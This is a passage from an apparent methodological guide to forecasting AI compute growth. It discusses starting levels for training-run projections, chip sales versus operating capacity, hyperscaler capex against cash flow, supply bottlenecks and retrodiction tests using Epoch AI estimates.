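The forecaster should also be able to document the cause of an anomalous year with evidence outside the series. A useful test is whether someone who knew about the event but had not seen the sales figures would have predicted an unusually high or low year, and which of the two. An announced export ban passes easily. The release of ChatGPT is less clear, since few people in November 2022 would have predicted its effect on chip sales.

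The same rule should apply to every series in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts chip sales in 2024 to avoid a high year, but starts capex in 2023, an unusual year, because the boom began then. Any difference between the resulting growth rates may come from the dates alone. If possible, a colleague who doesn't know how each decision would change the forecast should classify the years.

A year that fails the statistical test but has no documented cause should stay in the baseline. Unexplained surges and lulls are evidence of how uneven growth normally is, and leaving them out would make the forecast look more certain than it should.

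## Choosing the starting level of the projection

With a growth rate in hand, the forecaster still needs a level to apply it to. The usual candidates are the latest observation, the record, an average of recent values and the height of the fitted line at the present date. If the chosen level is r times too high, the projection crosses any threshold too early by:

years too early = log r / log g

At growth of 4.2x a year, a starting level twice the true one makes the projection reach every threshold about six months too early, and a starting level ten times the true one makes it 1.6 years too early.

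### Four candidates for training runs

Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Seven of them came out or were announced between February and May 2025 and have numerical estimates of their training compute. The table shows the starting levels a forecaster could take from those seven.

| Starting level | FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁸ at 4.2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Record (Grok 3) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 years |
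| Latest (Claude Opus 4) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 |
| Latest (Claude Sonnet 4) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 |
| Ordinary average | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 |
| Geometric mean | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 |
| Median | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 |

Anthropic released both Claude models on the same day, so the training-run data have two latest observations. Each training run is a separate project, so the size of the last one is weak evidence of the size of the next. The latest value is more useful for chip sales, where a rise tends to persist, but a single quarter can still be unrepresentative. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, so a projection from that quarter starts a third higher than one from the average of the second and third quarters.

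An average smooths out such jumps, but it gives the level at an earlier date. For sales growing 2.5x a year, the average of the last four quarters is 27% below the latest quarter. The forecaster can correct this by dating the average to the middle of the four quarters and projecting from there. For training runs, the kind of average also matters, since Grok 3 accounts for more than half of the ordinary average in the table.

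The fitted line uses all the data, so it is a good choice when growth has been steady and deviations from the trend are temporary. After a slowdown, the line ends too high. If growth fell from 6.3x to 2.5x a year halfway through a four-year baseline period, a straight line fitted to the logarithms would end 58% above the true level. Its slope would also be too steep, and together the two errors would make a four-year forecast ten times too high.

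### Records and typical models

A forecast of the largest training run can start from the record, provided that the growth rate also describes the largest runs. Many forecasters instead combine a record with a rate fitted to a wider group of models. If the forecast is for a typical leading model, Grok 3 is about nine times too high as a starting level for mid-2025. If it is for the largest run, the rate is right only if the gap between the record and the other models stays constant.

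The gap between the compute used for the largest training runs and for the best models has not stayed constant. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the compute of the largest runs was growing 5x a year, but most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of less than 1.6x a year. The largest models were often not the best ones, so a forecaster interested in the best models would have needed a different starting level and growth rate.

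Estimates of record compute also tend to be too high, because when the figures are uncertain, the model ranked first is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

GPT-5 shows the opposite problem with starting from the latest observation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, a trend that would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably used less compute than even GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that extra post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text) improved a smaller model more cheaply, and it was under pressure to release something quickly. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. A projection starting from GPT-5 would therefore have carried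 a temporary drop into every later year.

GPT-4.5 isn't a much firmer starting point. Epoch AI's list gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its training compute. In its discussion of GPT-5, Epoch AI used a rough figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's initial training. At Grok 4's cost per operation, that would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly three times the listed estimate.

### Dates from Grok 4

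Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the natural starting point for projecting the largest training run. The next table gives the time from that level to 10²⁸ FLOP at three growth rates, taken from different fits to the same frontier models. The second row starts instead from 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly midway between GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 on a logarithmic scale.

| Starting level | 3.3x a year | 4.2x | 5.3x |
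|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1.8 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The lower starting level adds 1.1 years to the projection at 4.2x growth. Switching from the fastest growth rate to the slowest adds 0.7 years to the projection from Grok 4, so over this distance the starting level matters more than the growth rate.

The Grok 4 figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that the training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, the chips would have had to run at about 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is near the top of the 20% to 60% range in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A lower percentage would be enough if xAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic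 for some of the work. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶ and the crossing would come three months later.

### When the newest models have no estimate

The date of the starting level matters as much as its size. If a projection starts from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, when Grok 4 was released, growth of 4.2x a year reaches 10²⁸ FLOP in August 2027. A forecaster who uses the same figure as the level for November 2026 gets December 2028.

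Newer figures are hard to find. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP includes nothing released after mid-2025, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It has compared the capabilities of 2026 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but neither is on the compute list.

Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for known compute figures. When Epoch AI used them to estimate the training compute of models whose true figures it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or about half a year of growth. It doesn't use this method for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. Most leading models of 2026 are reasoning models.

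The forecaster could carry Grok 4's level forward along the trend, which gives about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for November 2026. But this assumes that the trend held for 16 months in which nobody has measured it. Josh You of Epoch AI doubted that it would, estimating in Transformer's article that no new run of 10²⁷ FLOP in initial training would appear until 2027, because a developer such as OpenAI would have had to devote about half its GPUs to it for three months. If the first such run came in January 2027 and growth then continued at 4.2x per year, runs would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in August 2028, a year later than the trend from Grok 4 implies.

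OpenAI's total computing capacity offers a rough check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts it at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A quarter of that capacity, running for 90 days at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. OpenAI also planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, so capacity doesn't rule out the higher figure of 3.4 × 10²⁷. But capacity shows only what OpenAI could have trained. Without better evidence, the forecaster should project from both 5 × 10²⁶ and 3.4 × 10²⁷ and report both results.

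Even a recent publication can contain an outdated level. The September 2026 summary that names Grok 4 also puts the largest AI data centre at 700,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's documentation from the same month implies about 1.1 million for Colossus 2. The record has grown by 3.3x a year, so the lower figure is about five months out of date.

### Chips sold and chips in operation

The starting level for chips depends mostly on how it is defined. The figures below all describe AI chips in 2025 and come from Epoch AI's estimates.

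| Quantity | H100e |
|---|---|
| Sold during 2025 | about 13 million |
| Third-quarter sales, as a yearly rate | about 16 million |
| Sold by the end of 2025, all years | about 20 million |
| In operation at the end of 2025, one-quarter delay | about 16 million |
| In operation at the end of 2025, two-quarter delay | about 12 million |

An annual total reflects the rate of sales around the middle of the year, and a quarterly figure reflects the rate around the middle of that quarter. If sales grow 2.5x a year, the annualized fourth-quarter rate is 36% above the total for the year. A forecaster who projects from that rate and labels the result as annual sales will therefore be 36% too high in every year. The year-end stock is a different quantity from sales, but it can be close enough in size that using it by mistake goes unnoticed.

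The delay between sale and operation has two main causes. Nvidia may first sell the chips to a company that builds them into servers, and the cloud company that receives the servers then has to install them. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Epoch AI assumes a total delay of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one quarter, and says detailed evidence is lacking.

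A constant delay between sale and operation lowers the starting level without changing the growth rate. If the stock of chips triples every year, a one-quarter delay leaves 76% of the chips sold in operation, and a two-quarter delay leaves 58%. A change in the delay affects growth temporarily. Shortening it from three months to one would give a one-time increase in operating capacity of about 20%. Overheating server racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months in early 2025, so a forecast starting from operating capacity at that time would have started unusually low relative to sales.

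Applying one delay to all chips can also mislead. Epoch AI gives the example of an industry in which two-thirds of chips start running a year after sale and the rest start almost immediately. If 20 million H100e have been sold and the total has tripled in a year, about 11 million are running. Assuming a one-year delay for every chip gives 6.7 million. Using the average delay of eight months gives 9.6 million, which is still too low because most of the chips were sold in the past year and some of those are already running.

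Operating capacity is the right starting level for forecasting how much training or inference AI developers can run. Sales are a better starting level for forecasting chip production or spending.

### Counting models above a threshold

The starting level directly affects how many models are projected to exceed the compute thresholds used in laws. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The US AI Diffusion Framework, which the US government dropped in May 2025, used 10²⁶ FLOP. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give a median forecast of 165 models above the first threshold by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above the second (45 to 148). The forecasts count only notable models, so the true numbers could be higher, though the laws would not cover every model counted.

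Kumar and Manning took GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as the largest model of 2024 and assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow by a median of 4.1x a year. They divided each year's training compute among models according to a pattern from 2017 to 2023. Models up to a given size together use a share of the total roughly equal to that size divided by the size of the largest run. Compute is then spread evenly across model sizes, and since small models need less of it each, there are more of them. The number of new models above a threshold T in a year is about:

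N = ln(M / T) / s

M is the compute of the largest run, and s is its share of all training compute that year. The median s in Kumar and Manning's forecast is about 16%. When M grows 4.1x, N rises by about nine. Their median count of models above 10²⁶ FLOP rises by 7 in 2025, then by 17, 23 and 34, so it accelerates, but more slowly than an exponential would.

If M starts ten times lower, N falls by about 15 models a year. This reduction matters most for thresholds near the frontier. Based on Kumar and Manning's results for thresholds ten times higher, the lower start would reduce their median for the end of 2028 from 165 models to about 104 above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 81 to 27 above 10²⁶, and from 27 to 3 above 10²⁷.

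A month later, Epoch AI published its own forecast with an interactive tool. It calculated the starting level from a computing cluster costing about $3 billion at the start of 2025, a training run of 100 days, and the H100's price and speed. The middle values of these inputs give about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 3. Epoch AI dated the H100 to July 2023, ten months after its launch, because models trained on a new chip take time to appear.

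Its median forecast was 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2027 was 47. The forecasts also differ in growth rate and in how they distribute models by size, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the starting level. The 2026 forecast is also hard to check. Epoch AI has numerical estimates above 10²⁶ for Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rest of the ten may be missing because developers didn't publish enough to estimate their compute. The two estimates above put GPT-4.5 on opposite sides of the threshold.

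A threshold can instead be set relative to the largest run, for example by covering every model within one order of magnitude of it. Then T is M/10, so M cancels and the formula becomes ln(10) / s. Neither the starting level nor the growth rate affects the count. With s at 16%, this gives about 15 models a year. Kumar and Manning's median is 14 to 16 in every year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% intervals range from 6 to 35.

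The number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest stays steady only if the distribution of models does. From 2020 to 2023, the yearly counts were 7, 19, 16 and 11. Epoch AI expects the number near the frontier to grow 11% a year and reach 11 in 2030, with scenarios ranging from 3 to 56.

A regulator using such a threshold also has to know the size of the largest training run. If the largest is still Grok 4's, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and covers Claude Opus 4. If a developer has trained an undisclosed model with 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold is 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Claude Opus 4 falls well below it.

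## Checking whether the causes of past growth will continue

A forecast can still be bad even if the forecaster chooses a baseline period of sensible length, deals with its unusual years and picks a sound starting level, because growth in that period may have come from something that has to stop. Statistical tests on the past data can't reveal this, so the forecaster has to ask what drove the growth. One way is to write the quantity as a product of factors, measure how fast each grew, and judge whether each can keep growing at that rate.

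### Splitting the growth in training compute

For a training run, the product is:

training compute = chip speed × number of chips × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the first three factors, using frontier models released since 2018.

| Factor | Growth | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
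| Chip speed | 1.41x a year | 1.36x to 1.48x |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |

Measured in orders of magnitude, about 40% of the growth came from using more chips and about a third from training for longer. Epoch AI left out utilisation because it had estimates for only 22 models. Those estimates suggested that utilisation rose about 1.1x a year.

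The three factors multiply to about 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI gets by fitting training compute directly. The two figures differ because of missing data. The database may have the training time of one model and only the chip count of another, so each trend is fitted to a slightly different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the combined trend is 4.3x a year.

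If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth would fall from 3.6x to 2.4x a year. Over four years, that means a 32-fold increase instead of a 177-fold one. A forecaster who prefers the direct estimate of 4.2x a year can divide it by 1.53, which gives 2.7x a year and a 55-fold increase over the same four years.

Choosing a different start year wouldn't have exposed this problem. Epoch AI tried start years from 2017 to 2019 and got very similar results, except that chip speed grew 1.6x a year when the data started in 2017.

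### How long a training run can usefully last

Training runs can't keep getting longer because a developer that starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when waiting becomes the better choice. Suppose a developer with a fixed budget has to finish by date D, starts at date S, and can't upgrade its hardware or algorithms during the run. If the technology improves at a continuous rate r, the effective compute of the run is proportional to:

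e^(rS) × (D − S)

Starting later raises the first term and lowers the second. The product is largest when D − S equals 1/r, so no run should last longer than that. With h for the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar and a for the yearly improvement in algorithms, the limit is:

longest useful run, in years = 1 / (ln h + ln a)

The limit on how long a training run should last depends heavily on which trends the forecaster includes. According to *The longest training run*, the limit is 3.55 years if only hardware improves and 1.22 years if algorithms improve too. If the developer's budget also grows while the developer waits to start, the limit drops to two and a half months.

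Epoch AI later updated the calculation with improvements of 1.35x a year for hardware and 3x for algorithms, which give a limit on training time of 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2). It put less weight on rising budgets because it thinks developers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way. Training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and at that pace would reach the limit in May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). An earlier Epoch AI calculation, which assumed a limit of one year, gave March 2029.

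For a four-year forecast made in late 2026, the difference between those dates matters less than whether the forecaster includes a limit at all. Runs would become almost four times as long if their length grew 1.4x a year for all four years, but only about 1.2 times as long if growth stopped in May 2027.

Developers could respond by training on more chips, by building clusters faster or spreading a run across several of them. To make up for constant training time, the number of chips in the largest runs would have to grow 2.6x a year instead of 1.69x. That seems possible for a while, since OpenAI's total computing capacity has recently grown about 4x a year. The 2.4x figure is therefore more suitable as a low case than as a central forecast.

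### An early argument about affordability

Two months after OpenAI published its 3.4-month doubling time, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) calculated when such growth would become unaffordable. Compute for the largest experiment was growing about tenfold a year while the price of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run.

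Carey then assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Growth would reach the company's limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government's limit in 5 to 6. A thousandfold gain from specialised chips would add another 3 to 4 years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

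Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional committee that he expected the growth in training compute to continue for another five years on existing hardware technology. If it had, a training run in mid-2023 would have used about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the compute of GPT-4.

Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but cost didn't end it in the way Carey calculated. Carey's figures implied that the largest training run would reach the private ceiling in 2022, at about 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest run known today, Grok 4, came three years later and used half as much compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-4 cost only about $100 million to train. Carey had called the dates upper bounds and warned that growth might stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than people expected.

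The spending ceilings look low today. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, although that covers far more than one experiment. Yet a ceiling ten times higher would have extended Carey's dates by little more than a year, because costs were rising so fast. For frontier training since 2018, compute has grown 4.2x a year and computing power per dollar 1.35x a year, which implies that costs rise tenfold about every two years. A tenfold error in the ceiling would therefore now shift the date by about two years, so the forecaster has to estimate the ceiling more carefully.

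### Growing by taking a larger share

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's only while its share of the total rises. Similarly, the training compute of language models could grow faster than that of frontier models only until it caught up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's installed capacity tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share grew by about a third that year, to between 10% and 15% of the chips in operation.

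Epoch AI illustrates the consequence with an example in which two developers together hold 20% of the world's compute, roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Their compute grows 4x a year, while the world's grows 3x.

| Years from the start | Combined share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |

Epoch AI rounds the last figure to about 80%. Seven months later the two companies would own the entire world total, and from then on their holdings could grow no faster than that total. In practice they would reach the limit earlier, because Google, Meta and many smaller users also want chips.

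The two developers would reach the limit sooner if the world total grew more slowly. If the total grew 2.5x a year and the developers still grew 4x, they would reach it in 3.4 years instead of 5.6. A forecaster who lowers the growth rate for chip sales but leaves the developers' growth at 4x therefore makes the two forecasts less compatible.

OpenAI's 4x also rests on only three year-end figures, which Epoch AI itself says are too few for a reliable trend. The figures leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add 25%. OpenAI's plans suggest that growth will slow somewhat. Its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, after tripling in each of the two previous years. OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. If that is 12 GW, power use would grow 2.5x a year, before counting any gain from more efficient chips.

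Once the leading developers have no share left to gain, they can keep growing 4x a year only if the whole industry does. Epoch AI calculates that spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Two doublings would take it to $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

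### Spending and cash flow

Spending has itself been rising as a share of the cash that the largest buyers earn. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the capex of the five hyperscalers with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. Using data since the second quarter of 2023, it found that capex was growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend up to five quarters earlier moved that date by no more than about one quarter in either direction.

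Capex overtook operating cash flow roughly when expected. In the first nine months of 2026, the same five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex and generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow, according to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Advisor Perspectives (2026) puts the start of the shortfall in the second quarter.

Capex had doubled from a year earlier, while cash flow had risen 29%. The rest of the increase came from capex rising from 66% of cash flow to 103%:

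growth in capex = growth in cash flow × growth in capex relative to cash flow

2.0 = 1.29 × 1.56

If capex stayed at its present ratio to cash flow, it would grow only as fast as cash flow, at 23% to 29% a year. With the usual 30% yearly improvement in computing power per dollar, computing power sold would then grow 1.6x to 1.7x a year, or six- to eightfold over four years, compared with 24-fold if capex keeps growing 70% a year.

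Companies had not cut back on capital spending by the autumn of 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Microsoft lowered its plan for the year by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. The industry expects the big companies' capex to reach $1.3 trillion in 2027 (王 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). The rating agency S&P expects six large buyers to spend more than their operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

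Some of the money has come from sources that companies can use up. The five companies in the Reuters analysis cut their share buybacks by 83%, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, and have little left to cut.

Debt is a larger source of funding. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of borrowing for Anthropic's data centres and chips, a programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion for the chips alone. Broadcom, which supplies them, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and wanted 8.5% on the rest, which they would recover last in a default.

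Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The Anthropic case supports that for the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about 2030, because $50 billion is small compared with the $720 billion to $740 billion that the four companies in Fitzgerald's count plan to spend in 2026, and because lenders will expect repayment from later revenue. A forecaster can reasonably assume that capex will grow faster than cash flow for a while, but should state how much borrowing the forecast requires.

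### Forecasting from the supply of chips

A forecaster can start from how many chips manufacturers will be able to make, rather than from what buyers can afford. Dean (2025) did this in *Compute Forecast*, written for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean expected computing power per unit of chip area to improve 1.35x a year and the total area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65x a year. Together these give growth of about 2.25x a year, with 100 million H100e in the world by the end of 2027.

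The 1.35x is a historical trend from Epoch AI. The 1.65x is based on two bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to processors. Manufacturers had reportedly expanded both about 2.5x in 2024 but planned for only about 1.6x a year afterwards. Dean chose 2x, between those two rates, then divided by 1.2 because new chips are harder to make.

Later estimates allow a check on the first part of the path.

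| Quantity (H100e) | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| Added in 2025 | 11 million | about 13 million |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Growth of the total in 2025 | 2.1x | about 3x |

Dean's total for the end of 2025 looks accurate only because the starting level was too high and the growth rate too low, and the two errors offset each other. For mid-2026, Dean's projection gives about 27 million H100e, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 33 million.

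Dean's forecast of training runs, by contrast, was too high. Dean predicted that the leading company would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025 and one of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026, both well above any run known today. This forecast also relied on assumptions about the company's share of the world's chips and the fraction of those chips it would use for training, so errors in either could make it wrong even if the forecast of chip supply was accurate.

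Dean expected growth in chip production to slow from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year after 2027, again because a share would stop rising, in this case AI chips' share of TSMC's most advanced production lines. That share was at most 3% in 2023 and would reach about 40% by 2027 if AI chip production doubled every year. Manufacturers would then have to build new factories to keep pace, and Dean put growth in factory capacity at about 15% a year.

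Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that growth in world compute, which was 3.4x a year in the past and is 2.2x now, will slow to 1.25x by 2031. The expected bottleneck is the supply of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Projected capacity rises from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. A steady decline in growth from 2.2x to 1.25x over those five years gives almost exactly that figure, while constant growth of 2.2x would give about 1,500 GW.

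By the same forecast, all the EUV machines likely to exist in 2031 could produce at most 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 to 2031, even if they made nothing else. If that estimate is roughly right, 2.2x growth in power can't last until 2031. If growth in power slows to 1.25x a year by then, computing power could still grow faster, because chips also do more work per watt. In Dean's figures, the power needed per H100e falls by about a fifth each year. If that continued, 1.25x growth in gigawatts would mean about 1.55x growth in H100e.

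Europe 2031 draws heavily on the work behind Dean's forecast, so the two forecasts aren't independent evidence. Both also depend on the choice of baseline. If Dean had kept the 2.5x expansion of 2024 and divided it by the same 1.2, total growth would have been 2.8x a year, close to the 2.7x growth in new capacity that Epoch AI found for 2025. Using the manufacturers' 1.6x would have given 1.8x. From Dean's starting level of 10 million H100e in March 2025, those rates lead to about 170 million and 50 million, respectively, by the end of 2027. A forecast built from supply still needs a baseline, but for packaging and memory instead of chip sales, and the data on those are scarcer.

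People who trust the trend can also point out that forecasters have often set limits too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts' forecast for 2026 AI capex rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July. Manufacturers expand when customers pay enough, and a forecaster who lists current bottlenecks can easily overlook how they will be solved.

That reply is strongest for limits that more money can lift within a year or two, such as packaging capacity. It is weaker for a factory that takes years to build, and it doesn't apply to a share that has reached 100%. A reasonable forecast could therefore use the recent growth rate for the first year or two, then lower it as the limits that take longer to lift begin to slow growth, with separate scenarios for those limits taking effect early or late.

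### Slower compute growth and AI task lengths

Some forecasts of AI abilities also implicitly depend on compute growth. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that these systems complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. It found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower compute growth would affect that trend.

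In their model, task length depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. Since task length and compute both grew at roughly constant rates over the same years, they derive a simple rule, with growth measured in OOMs a year:

future growth in task length = future growth in compute × (past growth in task length / past growth in compute)

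If compute growth halves, the doubling time for task length rises from seven months to fourteen. Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's reported spending plans, under which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. AI systems would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80% reliability is longer, at seven years, because systems reach that level later and more of the progress happens after the slowdown.

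The rule depends on strong assumptions, including that AI systems will not speed up AI research so much that algorithms improve rapidly without more compute. The basic version also ignores human researchers, but when they are included, halving compute growth still cuts growth in task length by about 45%, compared with 50% in the basic version.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but share the same algorithms. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They called this evidence limited. The ratio in the rule also depends on a baseline period, because they estimated it from OpenAI's models and spending between 2018 and 2025. If task length grew faster relative to compute in later years, that ratio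 would be too low and the projected delays too long.

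## Testing the choice and reporting it

A forecaster can test a baseline period on past data before relying on it. In a retrodiction, they pick an earlier date as the forecast origin, set aside all later data, estimate growth from what remains, and compare the forecast with what happened. This tests the whole procedure, including the choice of models and the starting level, so a bad result doesn't by itself show that the baseline period was wrong.

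### Predicting GPT-4 from GPT-3

In 2024, Epoch AI ran a retrodiction on training compute. It started from GPT-3, which came out in late May 2020 and used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The targets were GPT-4, from March 2023, which Epoch AI estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, which it estimated at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A forecaster in mid-2020 could have defended very different growth rates. Epoch AI found that compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models in data from 2010 to June 2020. OpenAI's doubling time from 2018 implies 11.5x a year. The table extrapolates from GPT-3 at each rate.

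| Growth factor | GPT-4 (FLOP) | Forecast ÷ estimate | Gemini Ultra (FLOP) | Forecast ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x a year (notable models) | 8 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 |
| 6.9x (frontier models) | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 |
| 11.5x (OpenAI, 2018) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 14 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 33 |

Epoch AI considered growth of 3x to 7x a year reasonably consistent with both models. But in 2020, both growth rates would have looked more certain than they turned out to be. The 90% interval for notable models, 2.7x to 3.8x a year, puts GPT-4 between 5 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The interval for frontier models, 5.9x to 8.0x a year, puts it between 4 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 falls between these two ranges.

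Averaging the two rates in orders of magnitude, as a forecaster might do with several baseline periods, gives growth of 4.7x a year and a prediction of 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is very close to the estimate for GPT-4, but it could be luck. The estimate is also uncertain enough that a test against one model can't settle much.

Epoch AI's preferred range of 4x to 5x a year did better than either rate from 2020. It predicts 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, and the compute estimates for both models fall within those ranges. But nobody in 2020 could have known to use 4x to 5x, because Epoch AI fitted the rates behind it to models released up to May 2024, including these two. The match is therefore weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Epoch AI describes 5x as similar to the frontier trend before 2020, but its own fit to the earlier data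 gives 6.9x.

Models released after Epoch AI published that range provide a better test of it. Starting from Gemini Ultra, growth of 4x to 5x a year predicts a largest training run of 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. Grok 4 came out that month, and Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, falls within the predicted range. For November 2026, the same growth rates predict 3 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least six times the largest known run. Nobody can judge that prediction until the newest models have compute estimates.

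Whether a forecast looks too high or too low can depend on the date of the comparison. The day before GPT-4's release, the record on Epoch AI's current list was about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the forecast based on 3.2x growth would have been almost three times too high. GPT-4 used 7.8 times as much compute as that record, so a day later the same forecast was less than half the new record. Testing only on days when someone sets a record makes fast growth rates look better than they are, so forecasters should compare the forecast with the record at regular intervals.

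A strict retrodiction would also use the data as they stood on the date the forecast starts from, because testing on revised data tends to make forecasting look easier than it was. Epoch AI's test left out the later models but used its 2024 estimates for the earlier ones. A forecaster in 2020 would have used OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, which is about 230 times Epoch AI's current estimate.

### Moving the forecast origin

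One retrodiction gives one result, which may depend on an unusual starting point or outcome. In the repeated form, the forecaster moves the origin forward through the data and makes a new forecast each time, always using the same rule for choosing the baseline period. The error of each forecast, in OOMs, is:

error = log₁₀ (forecast / actual value)

Taking the square root of the average squared error then gives a typical error for each rule.

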